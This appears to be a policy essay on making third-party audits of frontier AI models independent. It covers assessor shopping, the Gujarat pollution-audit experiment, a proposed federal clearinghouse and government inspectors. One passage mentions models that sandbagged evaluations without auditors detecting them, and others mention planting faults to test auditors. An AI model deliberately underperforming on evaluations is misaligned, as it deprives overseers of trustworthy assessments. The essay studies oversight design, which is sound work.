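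Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord had made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, including outside security testing before release. NYU Stern pointed out at the time that nobody could enforce those commitments, and asked who would do the testing, whether the government would certify the testers and what criteria they would use. The 2026 accord also leaves these questions unanswered.

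The companies kept their 2023 promises unevenly. When researchers scored all 16 signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024, OpenAI got 83% and Apple 13%. A company with a low score may have done the work without publishing it, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company whose safety promises they can't confirm.

Internal controls can also fail when a company is in a hurry. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's summary, executives had asked for faster testing, and the testing lacked appropriate security checks. An external auditor might have supported the staff, but perhaps not if it was worried about losing the next year's contract.

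The law may give the accord some indirect force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised an independent audit it had never arranged would risk enforcement. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Customers and investors might also sue, though the accord is vague enough that a company could usually argue it had kept its word.

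### Shopping for a clean report

A developer that chooses its own assessor can skew the published findings even if every assessor is honest, because it can consult several in private and publish only the report it likes best.

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each assessor has a probability of 0.8 of finding it. A developer that hires one assessor and publishes the result has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it consults five, it fails to get a clean report only if all five find the fault:

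probability that all five find it = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

probability of at least one clean report = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The developer can therefore publish a clean report about two times in three, even though every assessor did competent work and reported its findings accurately. With ten assessors, the chance is 89%.

The calculation assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent, that the developer doesn't fix the fault between reports, and that it can keep unfavourable reports secret. The first assumption probably exaggerates the danger, because assessors often use similar tests and will tend to miss the same faults. If they all missed exactly the same ones, the chance of a clean report would be 20% whether the developer consulted one assessor or five. But the fixed figure of 0.8 may understate the danger, because an assessor who knows that the client wants a clean report may search less hard.

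Shopping also makes clean reports less informative. Suppose half of 1,000 models are faulty, and each assessor independently misses 20% of the faulty ones but never reports a fault that isn't there. If each developer uses one assessor, 100 faulty models and all 500 sound ones get clean reports, so about 17% of the models with clean reports are faulty. If each developer can consult up to five assessors, about 336 faulty models get a clean report, and the share rises to 40%. Readers who know about the shopping will trust everyone's reports less, including those of developers who didn't shop around.

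Developers can discuss scope and methods with five firms and hire the one that proposes the gentlest test, without paying for five full audits. A more blatant approach is to pay for full audits and choose which to publish. Something like this has already happened in New York, where several auditors of hiring software had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

Banning private testing would be a mistake, since a developer that consults five assessors and fixes what they find has done what the public should want. The harm comes from hiding the results. If the developer had to publish all five reports, the chance that the fault appeared in none of them would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them, so that a drug company can't quietly drop the ones that go badly. AI developers could likewise register every outside assessment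 when they commission it.

Registration would expose unpublished reports, but an assessor could still be lenient in the hope of getting more work. An experiment in India tested a way to remove that incentive.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires a yearly environmental audit of factories with a high potential to pollute. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid a private auditor from those the state's pollution regulator had approved. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and sent the results to the regulator. The regulator could withdraw its approval from auditors who filed false reports, but auditors who reported honestly risked losing clients.

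Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years. The rest kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** Factories no longer chose their auditors.
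- **Central payment.** Auditors got a flat fee from a common pool instead of a negotiated fee from the factory.
- **Back-checks.** Independent technical staff returned to some of the factories to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old system. They found that 59% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while auditors had reported only 7%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had made them up.

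Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a few dishonest firms don't fully explain the old system's failure.

The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This matters because an audit system could easily make reports more honest without changing anything else. Gujarat introduced random assignment more widely in 2015.

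The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether random assignment would work without the back-checks. The new fee was also higher than what factories usually paid, so part of the improvement may have come from auditors who could now afford to do the work.

### What would carry over to AI

An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has the same incentive to find few problems. Assigning auditors centrally would remove much of that incentive. It would also stop most assessor shopping, because developers could no longer choose the most lenient auditor.

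Back-checks could be easier for AI than for factories in one respect. A developer can store the exact version of a model that the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same tests on it, whereas the smoke one factory inspector measured is gone by the time a second arrives. The model's answers will vary a little between runs, but not by enough to hide a made-up result.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder because it requires a known right answer, which exists for a particulate reading but not for a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate. Auditing games suggest a partial solution. Whoever runs the system could occasionally send auditors a model with a planted fault, without telling them, and reward those who find it. As in the games, an auditor who finds planted faults may not find natural ones.

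Other differences are more discouraging:

1. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and mostly needed a reason to do it honestly. Honest AI auditors can still fail. The UK institute's auditors had every reason to identify the sandbagging models and did no better than chance.
2. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors. With six companies and a handful of qualified assessors, a developer could often guess who was coming, and the same people would meet year after year.
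3. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so an honest report could cost the owner a great deal. The accord gives nobody comparable power over an AI company.

The third difference seems the most serious. A truthful auditor under the accord would report to a committee of the company's own board. If the directors did nothing, the auditor could resign, and the public might never learn why.

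A developer can also influence an assessor by controlling its access. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face incident, only free credits, but it still worried about losing access to AI companies. Paying assessors centrally wouldn't solve this unless the developer also lost the power to choose which assessors get access.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

The day before the companies signed the accord, the Federation of American Scientists published Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a system much like Gujarat's. Under the proposal, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to stand between developers and auditors.

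The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms that met minimum standards, and the government would oversee those firms directly. Fees from participating developers would fund the audits and help new firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor when a developer needed an audit, so developers would still pay for audits but would no longer choose their auditors.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to a government agency that does the testing itself, partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. They expect agencies to become less neutral and less able to rely on their own expertise, and they think private auditors under public oversight could preserve some neutrality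 and expertise. However, the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and a president who could replace its leaders might influence which auditors it accredited and where it sent them.

The proposal includes two of the changes that Gujarat tested: central payment and random, or at least neutral, assignment of auditors. Government oversight of the auditing firms could provide back-checks. Paying auditors for accuracy is not one of the proposal's four main recommendations, but a clearinghouse that controlled the fees could add it.

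The main weakness is that the fee is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad audit could stay out and hire its own auditor, and that audit would count just as well under the accord. The clearinghouse would then mostly examine the companies that worried its designers least. Congress could make membership compulsory, or federal agencies could refuse to buy models that had not been through the clearinghouse. When the six companies meet to discuss standards, they could also agree to use it, which would be a good test of how seriously they take independence.

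Something similar could start without Congress. Tech Policy Press describes a pooled fund run independently of the developers that pay into it. To receive money, assessors would need a track record in red-teaming and good security of their own. Independent management would also reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. The AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran at first, is a precedent. But if a fund paid assessors without assigning them, developers could still shop for a favorable one.

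Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could take their business to whichever agency offered the best rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign the agencies instead. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. Companies that benefit from choosing who evaluates them will lobby to keep that choice, and AI companies have plenty of money for lobbying.

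### Inspectors who work for the government

The alternative is to send public officials. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026 that would do some version of this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, such as the Illinois audit requirement.

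| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies; makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

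*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for placing inspectors inside AI companies. Federal examiners already work inside large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to monitor weapons production. Outside researchers usually arrive at an AI company after something has gone wrong. Under the framework, federal agencies would first sort AI systems into hazard levels, each with required safeguards for the examiners to enforce. The accord has no such scale, and its auditors will have to use whatever standards the companies write.

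A public inspector doesn't depend on the developer for a contract, and a developer can't get reports from several governments and publish only the most favorable one. Taxpayers don't have to cover the cost of public inspection, and who can select and dismiss the auditor matters more than who pays. American nuclear plants, for example, pay most of the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects them, but they don't choose their inspectors.

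Even public inspectors can compete for the companies they inspect. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its type of banking licence, which moved it from one federal regulator to another with a reputation for leniency. The second regulator depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Congress later abolished it. A single AI regulator would avoid this problem, but its mistakes would matter more, because there might be no other evaluators to catch a fault it missed.

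Inspectors who work inside a company can also grow too close to it, as Edwards warned about Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. The nuclear commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Rotating inspectors would be harder in AI, where few people have the skills and the companies can offer them far more than a government salary.

The other risk is that officials use their power for the wrong reasons. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump has already taken control of the release of frontier models, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. It is objecting to a federal review of new models that is separate from the accord. If it is right, the administration that publicly tells companies to police themselves also privately decides when they may release a model. A statute like the MONITOR Act could make that power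 more accountable by setting out what the regulator may consider and letting developers challenge its decisions in court. But it would also make the power permanent, and a government could try to use it against a company whose politics it disliked.

Public and private assessment can coexist. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for developers' own testing, independent assessment by qualified outsiders, and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft gives up fairly little by taking this position, since it did not sign the accord and compulsory testing would apply first to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest models. The division of labour is still sensible, because governments hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors can't easily get, while private firms could examine the far larger number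 of less dangerous systems.

None of the three federal proposals is law. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028. By then, the six companies could have been using auditors they chose themselves for a year and a half.
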